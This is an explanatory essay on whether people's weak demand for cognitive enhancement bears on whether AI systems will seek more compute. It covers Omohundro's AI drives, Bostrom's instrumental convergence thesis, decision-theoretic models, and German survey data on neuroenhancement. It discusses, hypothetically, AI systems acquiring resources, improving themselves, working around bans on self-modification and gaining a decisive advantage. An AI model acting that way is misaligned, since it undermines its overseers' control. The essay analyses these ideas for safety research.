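# Human demand for cognitive enhancement as evidence about whether AI systems will seek more computing power

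## What is cognitive enhancement, and why would an agent want it?

Cognitive enhancement is any deliberate extension of an agent's ability to think, learn or decide. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, and the extension may be inside or outside the brain or program. Evening classes, notebooks, coffee and extra processors all count.

Better thinking helps with almost any aim, so nearly every agent has a reason to want cognitive enhancement. A shopkeeper who forecasts sales better wastes less stock, and a parent who understands a child's illness better chooses a better treatment. Yet many people make little effort to think better. They skip the evening class, forget to write things down, and spend a spare hour on something more pleasant.

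Several researchers have extended the simple argument to artificial intelligence (AI). They expect AI systems with almost any goal to seek more intelligence and more compute (the hardware and running time available to a program). If people are a fair test of the argument, their behaviour seems to be evidence against that expectation.

### What counts as enhancement

*Cognitive Enhancement*, a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2009), defines cognitive enhancement broadly as the amplification of the mind's core capacities through better "internal or external information processing systems". These capacities include attention, memory and reasoning. Internal methods include schooling, meditation, drugs and, in principle, genetic changes. External ones include pen and paper, calculators and search engines. The survey treats education as the prime example,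 and ranks the web and email among the most powerful enhancement software built by then.

Bostrom and Sandberg did not count learning one narrow skill as enhancement, nor repairing a specific defect, which is therapy. They admitted that therapy and enhancement are hard to separate. Someone with a naturally poor memory may take a memory drug and still remember less than a gifted person in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, yet the first person is the enhanced one. They also excluded improvements in social organisation that do not work directly through technology. It helps to include these when comparing people with programs, since a patient who gets a second opinion has extended an ability to decide, even without a machine.

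How broadly we define cognitive enhancement affects how much demand for it we find. A person who would never take a pill to think faster may have spent sixteen years in school and may carry a phone everywhere. If we counted only pills, we would conclude that people are indifferent to enhancement.

### Goals, limits and comparisons

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach something else. If a grandmother learns Portuguese to talk with her grandchildren in Lisbon, the conversations are the final goal and learning Portuguese is an instrumental one. The same thing can be both, since some people also love languages and keep studying them long after they know enough to be useful.

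Real agents are also bounded. Thinking takes time, energy or money, so they cannot work out every consequence of every choice. A shopper who picks a decent toaster after ten minutes, without comparing all two hundred on sale, is behaving sensibly for a bounded agent. Programs are bounded too, and more compute lets them work out more consequences, but not all of them. A bounded agent therefore cannot calculate exactly how much an enhancement would be worth, so it has to guess, and even guessing takes effort.

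A reference class is the group of past cases that someone uses to predict a new one. A family planning a new kitchen might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The answer is a good guide if the jobs are alike, but not if the neighbours only replaced their cupboards. People who use human behaviour to predict how AI systems will behave are treating humans as a reference class, so the quality of their predictions also depends on how alike humans and AI systems are.

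### The claim that AI systems will want to improve themselves

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential early version of the argument about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

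Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, gives the plainest version of the reasoning. Most actions affect only a few outcomes, but a change to a system's own software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards. A chess program that finds a more efficient algorithm plays better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for one. Such changes are also dangerous because their effects last. An edit that subtly altered the program's goals would make its whole future worse by its present standards, so Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. The desire to preserve its goals can therefore give a system a reason to avoid self-improvement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to.

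Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. A system without access to its own code might build a second program to do the work, and one with a built-in revulsion to self-modification might find a way around that too. In the talk, he called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and pointed to the human self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion. A permanent improvement in performance is plainly worth having if the upgrade takes few resources, but his argument doesn't account for how many it would take.

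Bostrom (2012) took up the same idea with more qualifications in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals make success more likely for a wide range of aims in a wide range of situations. He includes cognitive enhancement among these goals, along with self-preservation, goal preservation, better technology and resource acquisition. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes the thesis as foundational to research on aligning AI with human intentions.

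Bostrom argues that many types of intelligent agent should come to want greater rationality and intelligence, because these tend to improve decisions, and better decisions make an agent more likely to reach its final goals. He discusses the exceptions at greater length. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Some improvements are useless in practice. For example, a person whose beliefs about probabilities are slightly inconsistent can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but avoiding bookmakers is easier than correcting the beliefs. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, and some people prefer not to know certain things. Bostrom remarked that all of these considerations often apply to human beings, so his 2012 thesis already allows for people who don't seek enhancement.

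Bostrom wrote that a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on enhancement in at least one special case, when two conditions hold. First, the agent's final goals are fairly unbounded, so that more is always better, as with calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Second, the agent is in a position to become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. Being first could give it a decisive advantage and let it shape the future to its preferences.

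An agent with a modest goal might still seek a lot of resources. On Bostrom's account, an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck that it had made them properly. It would do so only if this required giving up nothing that mattered to it and it had no better use for its time.

### When an enhancement pays

These considerations fit into a simple cost-benefit test. Let *n* be the number of future decisions that an enhancement would improve, *g* the average gain per decision, *c* the cost of getting the enhancement, and *r* the expected loss from side effects. The agent measures all the gains and losses by its own goals. The enhancement is worth getting when

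*n* × *g* > *c* + *r*

and when no other use of the same resources does better.

A bookkeeper is considering a course on spreadsheets. The fees and the value of the lost evenings total $1,500. The bookkeeper expects to do 500 more jobs before retiring and to save $4 on each, and estimates the risk of new kinds of mistakes at $100. The course passes the first part of the test because the $2,000 gain exceeds the $1,600 total cost by $400. It fails the second part if the same money and evenings could earn a net $600 in some other way. A colleague with only 100 jobs left would gain just $400, which is less than the fees and evenings alone, so the course would not be worth taking.

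Bostrom's exceptions each change one of the terms. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Once it has settled, *n* is close to zero and brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. Good advisers reduce *g*, because the agent would have decided well anyway. In formal models, the value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it, so a fact that will never change a decision is worth nothing. The race to become the first superintelligence raises *g*, because a few decisions there could bring enormous gains.

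The cost *c* varies widely between methods. Bostrom and Sandberg noted that a cheap, safe pill could bring a large benefit for its cost compared with extra years of education. They also gave examples of *r*. Mice engineered for better memory turned out to be more sensitive to some kinds of pain, and a drug that strengthened human memory might make its users remember a lot of trivia.

The test is a simplification. Decisions differ in importance, an impatient agent gives distant ones less weight, and someone who enjoys learning gets a benefit that the left-hand side omits. But the test shows why Omohundro's argument has force. A program that expects to run for a very long time has a very large *n*, which can justify giving up a lot for a small improvement.

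### Usefulness, demand and drive

Discussions of cognitive enhancement often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether an enhancement would help an agent, whether the agent will get it given what it would have to give up, and whether the agent feels any urge to have it.

An agent may have good reason not to pursue something that would be useful to it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with a philosopher's ends, but trying to become one would take more time than the wealth is worth and would probably fail anyway. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to upgrade itself first, because that would delay the delivery.

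A common reply is that enhancement would cost a superintelligence little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so a claim about low costs is already a claim about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right, because the number of hours an upgrade takes does not depend on what the agent wants. How much those hours matter to the agent does depend on its goals, and they matter a great deal to the milk-deliverer.

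An agent may also decline a step that would serve its goals because the step conflicts with its other values. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad adds that nearly everyone seeks some money, far fewer seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Compute could follow the same pattern, so evidence that an AI system wants some compute would not show that it wants as much as it can get.

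Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other plans, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it. A program could likewise request more servers whenever its calculations favoured doing so, without anything resembling ambition. Conversely, some people sincerely wish they were cleverer and do nothing about it.

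People may pass up cognitive enhancement because the available options are weak, costly or risky, or because they don't much want it, even when it would benefit them.

### Can anyone predict demand without knowing the goals?

Instrumental convergence is attractive as a forecasting tool because it seems to work without knowing what an AI wants. Gallow tested this with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome for the world has a number for how much Sia would like it. Gallow assumed that these numbers have the same average for every outcome, that they are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that knowing one number doesn't help predict another.

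Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of her numbers weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome. The difference in expected utility between two acts, "enhance" and "carry on", is a weighted sum of the random numbers, with weights that add up to zero. Each number's distribution is symmetrical about the same average, so the distribution of the difference is symmetrical about zero, and Sia is exactly as likely to prefer carrying on as to prefer enhancing.

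Gallow did find some tendencies when Sia has more options or decides in several stages. She tends to leave less to chance, keep her present desires, and make choices that lead to further choices. For example, she might be able to take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, today's will be her favourite only about one time in ten, so she will probably wait. Enhancement fits these tendencies badly. It may give her more choices later, but it also makes the future harder to foresee, because she cannot tell in advance what she will choose once she is cleverer. Gallow concluded that if Sia's desires are random, the odds that she will seek enhancement are no better than even.

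When Gallow posted a draft online in 2023, a reader objected that none of the models contained anything like enhancement. The reader proposed a world with a million time steps, in which an agent could invest early in intelligence, technology or resources and use them later, and noted that the agent would have to be bounded. An agent that already works out every consequence has no use for extra intelligence. Gallow replied that the theorems hold for any decision problem. In the reader's world, the tendency to favour more choices would conflict with the tendency to favour predictability, and Gallow could not say which would be stronger.

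The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a conclusion closer to Bostrom's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) compares positions an agent might occupy by the range of prospects it could bring about from each. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even run some risk to get there. Free information can't narrow the range, because the agent can ignore it, and Tarsney says the same of cognitive self-improvement that extracts more from existing evidence. Compute is an all-purpose resource and might widen the range in every direction, though Tarsney concedes that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

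Much of the disagreement depends on what the hypothetical agents can care about. Tarsney's agents rank only final outcomes, while Gallow's Sia may also care how she reaches them, including whether she altered her own mind. For her, enhancement therefore never just adds to the options she would have had without it. Neither model establishes what real AI systems will do, because developers train them for particular tasks rather than choosing their goals at random.

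Tarsney's positive results also depend heavily on the added power being free, meaning that the agent gives up nothing to get it. Real choices involve trade-offs, and then it is often impossible to say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth prefers the first position, because it can rule out the fourth. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is a half rather than a third.

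For this reason Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may have limited predictive use. It should predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything suits almost any goal. Bostrom had a similar agent in mind, one on the verge of becoming the first superintelligence. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet life, Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little about what AI systems will do.

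## How is human behaviour used as evidence about AI?

Mathematical models of agents with random goals give conflicting results about whether agents will seek enhancement, so some researchers have looked instead at agents that already exist. Human beings have goals, make plans and can improve their own thinking to some degree. If having goals is enough to make an agent want better thinking, people's behaviour should show that they want it.

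### Humans as possible counterexamples

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, assessed five well-known predictions, ending with Omohundro's paper on AI drives. One of their tests for a forecasting model is whether it would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. For example, the economist Robin Hanson used the timing of earlier upheavals, such as farming and industry, to predict when an AI revolution would come. Those upheavals could easily have come at other times, so the pattern may be an accident. Omohundro's argument is philosophical and doesn't rely on historical data that could be varied in this way, so they looked for real agents that might contradict it, and chose humans.

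They divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI of an ordinary design could end up with drives to improve itself, acquire resources and so on. The strong claim is that it very probably would. Their argument against taking the strong claim for granted runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI could have any motivation that a human has.
2. If the drives are generic, so that nearly all agents with goals acquire them, humans should have them too.
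3. Many humans do not try to become more rational, and some actively avoid it.
4. Anyone who accepts the strong claim must therefore believe either that advanced AIs will have different motivations from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary humans would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent.

Armstrong and colleagues thought this position might well be right, but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. They left open whether AIs will seek enhancement, and asked those who expect it to explain why so many people don't seek it.

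The idea that an AI could have any human motivation rests on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defended the thesis partly with human cases. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists several scientists who did great evil, including Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist who directed Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. Such cases hint that high intelligence does little to make people good. But the thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. An AI could have the motives of a contented monk, for example, but a forecaster would still need to know how likely anyone is to build one.

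The premise that humans should share any generic drive is easier to dispute, because "nearly all" leaves room for exceptions. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, had brains of almost the same design. Humanity could therefore be an exception to the rule. This defence relies on advanced AIs being different from people, so it becomes weaker the more closely developers copy people. In the extreme case, Bostrom notes, a computer simulation of a particular human brain might inherit that person's motives.

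As evidence that people don't seek rationality, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that financial traders come closest to maximising anything, and only at work. Some people avoid learning on principle. The Puritan minister John Cotton, for example, warned that "the more learned and witty you bee, the more fit to act for Satan". Others sacrifice mental ability for pleasure, and Armstrong and colleagues cited a study of brain shrinkage in alcoholics as an example. Many people also reject high-powered careers.

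Omohundro counted people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis. One reply was that people who lack this desire must then count as evidence against the thesis, unless his idea of self-improvement is too narrow. It would be too narrow if, for instance, it excluded someone who has no interest in logic but asks a knowledgeable friend before every large purchase.

### Rationality and thinking power

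These examples mostly concern rationality rather than thinking power. Omohundro expected AI systems to rewrite their goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and then to maximise expected utility, as Gallow's Sia does. He relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that other agents or the environment can exploit an agent that chooses in any other way. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might keep paying a penny to swap each drink for one they prefer until their money ran out.

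Armstrong and colleagues thought that the pressure to become rational in this sense could be quite weak. Real agents are bounded, so they would get only part of the benefit. The change could also destroy things that the agent cares about. A strict maximiser gives up anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent with a limited understanding of itself can't be sure that it has included everything. People are also fairly good at avoiding exploitation without being fully rational. They may buy a pointless extended warranty, but they rarely lose money repeatedly in the same obvious way. Finally, members of a group may agree to give up some rationality to stay together. The case for becoming rational is strongest in a competitive environment, where others are looking for weaknesses.

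Few of the worries that make people reluctant to become fully rational apply to computing power. A doctor may refuse to reduce everything that matters in life to numbers and still want a faster way to search the medical literature. That reluctance is therefore better evidence about utility functions than about whether an AI would want more processors.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the weak claim is almost certainly true, because each step towards self-improvement would help an AI achieve its original goal. The strong claim needs further assumptions, for instance that AI systems will have goals simpler than human morality and will sacrifice anything else to them. Even if those assumptions fail, they expected Omohundro's model to be a useful simplification, much as supply and demand curves are for predicting what people buy. Designers could explain how and why a particular AI would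 differ from the model.

They also noted that critics had often proposed easy refutations of such arguments, and that these had turned out to be flawed. They advised readers to distrust any counterargument that seems obvious until other people have examined it. This advice also applies to the observation that people don't bother to become smarter, which is another obvious counterargument.

### Would sensible agents behave as people do?

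Armstrong posted the argument on the discussion site LessWrong as *AI prediction case study 5*, and a reader there attacked nearly every example. The reader objected that Omohundro had never said humans maximise money, so it didn't matter that only traders come close to doing so. They also argued that someone who turns down a high-powered career may be maximising something else, such as time with their children. They dismissed Cotton's warning as a peculiar belief that had survived because it protected religious communities from education, which tends to go with weaker faith.

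Another reader agreed about careers but not about alcohol. This reader suggested that people who trade mental ability for pleasure either don't value rationality or fail to act on that value. The reply was that under Omohundro's thesis, rationality is an instrumental good, and agents are supposed to give up instrumental goods for things they want for their own sake. Similarly, people earn money to spend it on what they want, and spending it on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that they earned it for some other reason.

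The reply works well for a drinker who knows the downsides and thinks the evenings are worth it, but less well for one who drinks against their own better judgement. If a defender of the thesis described every failure to seek enhancement as a sensible trade, no human behaviour could count against the thesis. To keep it testable, the defender has to say in advance what a bad trade would look like, such as turning down a free, safe improvement that would help with something the person badly wants.

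The reader who objected to Armstrong's examples also argued that restraint may be the best policy for humans in their circumstances. Learning takes a lot of time that could go to other things. The reader recalled that a master's degree maximises lifetime income because a doctorate takes too long. People live short lives and are productive for only part of them. They also value a gain much less if they have to wait for it. The reader put this discount rate at rarely below 5 percent a year and often above 10 percent.

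An agent's discount rate can matter more than its lifespan when it decides whether to invest in itself. Suppose a $1,000 course would raise someone's income by $100 a year for forty years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra income is worth about $1,716 today, so a patient person should take the course. At 15 percent, it is worth about $664, so an impatient person should not. If both could work forever, the extra income would be worth $2,000 to the patient person and about $667 to the impatient one, who still shouldn't take the course. A very long life therefore gives an agent little extra reason to invest in itself unless the agent is also patient.

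The reader listed high discount rates among the constraints that almost no AI would face. But a discount rate at least partly reflects what an agent wants, and an AI could have a high one. Bostrom mentions a very high discount rate as one reason even a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology.

According to most of these replies, people seek little enhancement because the available options are weak, costly or risky. Armstrong's examples suggest instead that people simply don't much want it. The two explanations predict the same behaviour while the options remain poor, and differ only once effective, affordable and safe enhancements are available.

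### Social reasons to know less

The price explanation can easily leave out some of the reasons Bostrom gives for preferring less knowledge or intelligence. He mentions the time learning takes and the availability of experts, but also how other people react to what someone knows. A negotiator who hasn't been told the most an employer would pay can't reveal it. A husband who never reads his wife's messages shows that he trusts her, and she may also simply prefer that he not read them. Bostrom thought that making commitments, sending signals and respecting other people's wishes often matter more to people than simple cognitive gains.

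Some of these reasons could apply to an AI that has to work with people or with other AIs. A company might refuse to use a program that read every file it could reach, so a program that needed the company's cooperation would have a reason to leave most files alone. It would lose that reason if it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence could have reasons to acquire large amounts of resources even without the social motives that people have. People acquire far more than they need to survive, much of it for status, friends, mates and influence. Bostrom called it unwarranted to conclude that a superintelligence without a social world would stop at some modest level, perhaps with enough hardware to run its own mind. It could use additional resources in other ways, such as running faster or building backup systems.

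### Messy motives

An observer can't judge whether someone has passed up a worthwhile enhancement without knowing what that person wants. For example, a man might say that he wants to write a novel but watch television every evening and feel guilty about it. He is neglecting a useful writing course if the novel is his real goal, but he has no use for the course if he mainly wants comfortable evenings. He may also want both, in proportions that change over the day.

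*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, discusses four possible problems for the framework: "the messy case of human motivations", goals that refer to themselves, a challenge from physics due to Max Tegmark, and moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. The Philosophical Disquisitions interview *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019) covers, among other topics, incoherent goals and the difficulty of separating instrumental goals from final ones.

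If the theory applies only to agents with clear, stable goals, humans, whose motives are messy, fall outside it and are poor counterexamples. But AI systems may also turn out to have muddled goals, and then the theory might not apply to them either. Häggström judged all four challenges far from conclusive. He took them as reasons to be cautious about the theory's predictions, and described the theory as the only framework available for predicting what advanced AI systems would want.

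### What would help and what agents pursue

Even an agent with perfectly clear goals may leave something useful alone. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Goal Realization: some things would increase the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power in a catastrophic way.

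Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves directly from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, and human behaviour is evidence about that step. People who never open a book are no evidence against Goal Realization, since reading might still have helped them, but they are some evidence that agents can fail to pursue what would help. Human behaviour is also evidence about how far agents will go to get what they want. For example, nearly everyone wants some money, but few people would rob a bank for it.

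Thorstad also uses a human example to criticise arguments that count possible goals. The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, keeping options open tends to be the better choice under most ways of reshuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes. Thorstad imagines being able to help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make robbery the better choice. With blackmail added at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the possible arrangements favour a crime. People don't get their values by a random shuffle, so it would be absurd to conclude that a decent person had a three-in-four chance of turning out a criminal.

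Thorstad expects something similar of AI systems that can learn values and have had reasonably good, if imperfect, training. The comparison may understate how hard the AI developers' task is, because children share most of their parents' instincts, while Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care about anything that evolved creatures care about. Still, the example shows that counting possible goals is a poor way to estimate how likely an agent is to have them.

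Researchers can avoid the human comparison by questioning an AI directly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and said it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence about an actual AI system, but only about what it says, and a model may behave differently when it has a real task and the tools to carry it out.

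### The reference class problem

The reference class problem is that the same case belongs to many groups, and each leads to a different prediction. For example, an insurer may want to know how likely a 60-year-old woman is to die within ten years. She smokes, runs marathons and comes from a long-lived family. The death rate is higher among smokers than among women her age in general, and lower among marathon runners. Very few people share all her traits, so the group most like her is too small to give a reliable rate.

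The philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes two versions of the reference class problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The metaphysical version concerns what the woman's probability of dying is. Hájek answers that probabilities are always conditional on something, so she has one probability of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but no unconditional one. The epistemological version concerns which of these probabilities the insurer should rely on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

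AI systems are computer programs, commercial products and, at least in some respects, agents with goals, so they belong to many groups. Armstrong and colleagues call a prediction based on a group of similar cases an "outside view", and they note that forecasters rarely explain why the cases belong together. In their reading, Omohundro took the outside view without saying so, by grouping all agents that maximise a utility function and expecting them to behave similarly. Their objection uses a larger group that also includes people.

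A reference class is useful for prediction if its members share the cause of the behaviour in question. If people hold back from cognitive enhancement because learning is slow and brains are hard to alter safely, their restraint is evidence about AI systems only to the extent that those systems face similar difficulties. If people hold back because agents with goals generally have little interest in better thinking, AI systems should have little interest in it too. The choice of reference class therefore depends on why people hold back.

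This suggests looking at smaller groups of people. A program with access to spare servers is more like someone who can get a safe, effective enhancement for almost nothing than like a tired parent considering an evening degree, so the choices of people in the first position should carry more weight.

### How much should human restraint change anyone's mind?

Invented numbers make it easier to see how strong the evidence is. Suppose a forecaster is considering two hypotheses: that agents with goals are generally uninterested in enhancement, and that they seek it when it takes little money or effort. The forecaster starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then learns that human demand is weak. Surveys and spending figures are needed to measure how weak it really is, but this example assumes that it is weak.

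The forecaster should favour whichever hypothesis made the observation more likely. Say that a general lack of interest would lead to weak human demand with a probability of 0.9. If enhancement is expensive for most people, then weak demand would be unsurprising even among agents who would seek it if it were cheap, so give that hypothesis a probability of 0.6. The probability of a general lack of interest becomes

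0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

or 60 percent, a small change from 50. Now suppose instead that people already have cheap and effective ways to think better. Agents who seek enhancement when it is cheap would then be using them, so weak demand would be surprising, with a probability of perhaps 0.1. The result becomes

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

or 90 percent. The same observation about people gives a very different result depending on how well price explains it.

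The results also depend on the forecaster's initial probabilities. The table includes results for a forecaster who initially gave a general lack of interest a probability of only 20 percent.

| Probability of weak human demand if agents seek enhancement when it is cheap | Lack of interest, starting from 50% | Lack of interest, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 69% |

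Observing billions of people does not provide much stronger evidence than this, because their reasons for choosing are not independent. Ten independent groups that each gave the same weak evidence as in the 0.6 case would together move even odds to 98 percent. But people have similar brains and lifespans, and they choose from many of the same enhancements. If price explains why one person holds back, it probably explains why the next one does too. Adding more people who face the same choices gives a better estimate of how weak human demand is, but very little evidence about its cause.

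The numbers also depend on the assumption that whatever is true of people is true of AI systems. Suppose the forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that the two differ so much that human behaviour is irrelevant, and would return to even odds in that case. The 90 percent estimate then falls to 70 percent for AI systems, and the 60 percent estimate falls to 55 percent.

Two people can therefore agree on how little enhancement humans seek and still draw different conclusions about AI. One thinks people have long ignored cheap, effective ways to think better, and chooses a figure near 0.1. The other thinks the available methods are slow or do very little, and chooses 0.6 or more. If the right figure were 0.9, weak human demand would be equally likely under both hypotheses and so would not be evidence for either.

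## How many people try to improve the brain itself?

The worked example about human restraint assumed that people's demand for enhancement is weak. Researchers can check this for methods that act directly on the brain by asking people what they take. Most of the surveys are about drugs, drinks and food supplements, because almost anyone can take these, while few people have had the chance to choose an embryo or get a brain implant. The surveys measure what people try, whether or not it works. Someone who takes ginkgo to improve their memory shows demand for enhancement even if ginkgo does nothing.

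### What German adults take

The largest German survey on the subject is ENHANCE. Its researchers approached 47,406 adults in 2019 and 2020, analysed the answers of 22,101, and published the results in 2024. *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* (Milin, Ebel and Schäfer, 2026), a review of performance-related substance use in everyday life and work, uses the survey as one of its two main reference points.

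Respondents reported how often they had taken various substances in the past 12 months to strengthen their mental performance. Anyone who took something only for other reasons was supposed to answer "never". So a person who drinks coffee only for the taste doesn't count as a user, but one who also drinks it to wake up does.

| Taken to think better in the past year | Share of German adults |
|---|---|
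| Caffeinated drinks | 62.4% |
| Food supplements and home remedies | 31.4% |
| Cannabis | about 4% |
| Prescription drugs | 3.7% |
| Caffeine tablets | 2.5% |
| Amphetamines, cocaine and other illegal drugs | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 69.9% |

In the survey, 69.9 percent of adults try to enhance their thinking. The total falls to 7.8 percent if we leave out everything that people can buy without a prescription, so the estimate depends heavily on what we count as enhancement.

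The prescription figure excludes drugs that a doctor had advised for a particular illness. About a third of these users had taken the drugs once or twice in the year, while 29 percent had taken them at least 40 times. These frequent users therefore made up about 1 percent of all adults. Antidepressants were the most common, followed by beta blockers, which slow the heart and can reduce nervousness. Stimulants such as Ritalin, which most newspaper articles about "smart drugs" describe, came third.

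People with a diagnosed mental illness were much more likely than others to report taking prescription drugs to think better. Some of them may have been treating their own symptoms, which Bostrom and Sandberg would call therapy. The 3.7 percent figure may therefore overstate how many healthy people use prescription drugs for enhancement.

In ENHANCE, people in education were less likely than people with jobs to have taken these drugs in the past year, despite students' reputation for taking them. People on low incomes were more likely to have taken them than those on middle or high incomes. The researchers suggested that some people may use drugs to make up for poor prospects at work, but they didn't test this.

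Lifetime figures depend just as much on definitions. In ENHANCE, 16 percent of adults had at some point used a prescription or illegal drug to think better. Bagusat, Kunzler and colleagues (2018), in *Pharmacological neuroenhancement and the ability to recover from stress*, found a figure of 38.8 percent among 1,128 German adults, but they also counted drugs taken to improve mood, calm nerves or cope with stress. Their figure for prescription stimulants alone was 4.3 percent.

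### Why the sampling matters

ENHANCE used a panel run by the polling company forsa, which recruits members offline by random sampling from a telephone list. Nobody can volunteer for the panel. If people could, keen drug users would be more likely to sign up, which would make drug use look more common than it is.

People selected at random can still decline to answer. About 57 percent of those approached agreed to take part. Women, younger people and people with less education were underrepresented, so the researchers gave their answers more weight. Weighting can correct the balance between groups, but not a bias within one. If young men who take amphetamines are less willing to answer than other young men, the survey will underestimate amphetamine use among young men even after their answers are given more weight.

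People may also lie about using illegal drugs. The researchers promised anonymity, and fewer than 1 percent of respondents expected their answers to leak. Very few people dropped out when they reached the questions about drugs. These are good signs, though they can't show that everyone told the truth.

### The gap between use and willingness

The ENHANCE researchers also asked people whether they could imagine taking prescription drugs without a medical need for nine purposes, including better concentration, better memory and less nervousness. They counted 40.5 percent as at least somewhat willing, about eleven times the share who had taken such drugs in the past year.

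This definition of willingness was broad, since a respondent qualified by answering "about half/half" for just one of the nine purposes. When the researchers counted only answers of "probably" or "absolutely", the share fell to 24.9 percent. Only 7.7 percent answered "absolutely" for at least one purpose, which is still twice the share who had used the drugs.

One explanation for the gap is that these drugs are hard to get. In Germany they require a prescription, which a healthy person who wants to concentrate better will have trouble getting. The ENHANCE researchers thought use might therefore rise if willing people got the opportunity. This fits the price explanation, since obstacles to getting a drug can discourage use, as a high price can.

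But imagining something takes no effort and carries no risk. Few of the many people who can imagine running a marathon enter one. A respondent might also be willing only in special circumstances, such as before a frightening exam, which may not have arisen in the past year. If researchers asked about definite plans instead, the gap could shrink a good deal without any change in access.

Almost six in ten respondents answered "probably not" or "absolutely not" for all nine purposes. Some of them may see no need to think better, which would fit the motive explanation. Others may fear side effects or think it wrong to take medicine when healthy. The question didn't distinguish between these reasons.

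### A survey that found a boom

The Global Drug Survey is an annual anonymous web questionnaire. In 2017, 14 percent of its respondents said they had taken stimulants in the past year to boost their mental performance, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise*. The rate rose in all 15 countries studied, from 3 to 16 percent in France, from 5 to 23 percent in the United Kingdom, and from 20 to nearly 30 percent in the United States.

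The people who run the survey advise against using it this way: "Don't look to GDS for national estimates" (Winstock, Barratt and colleagues, 2016, *Methods and limitations*). Media organisations advertise the survey, and anyone who sees the link can answer. The average respondent is about 25, more than 70 percent have used an illegal drug in the past year, and more than half regularly go clubbing. This sample suits the survey's main purpose, because people who take a lot of drugs are the first to come across new ones.

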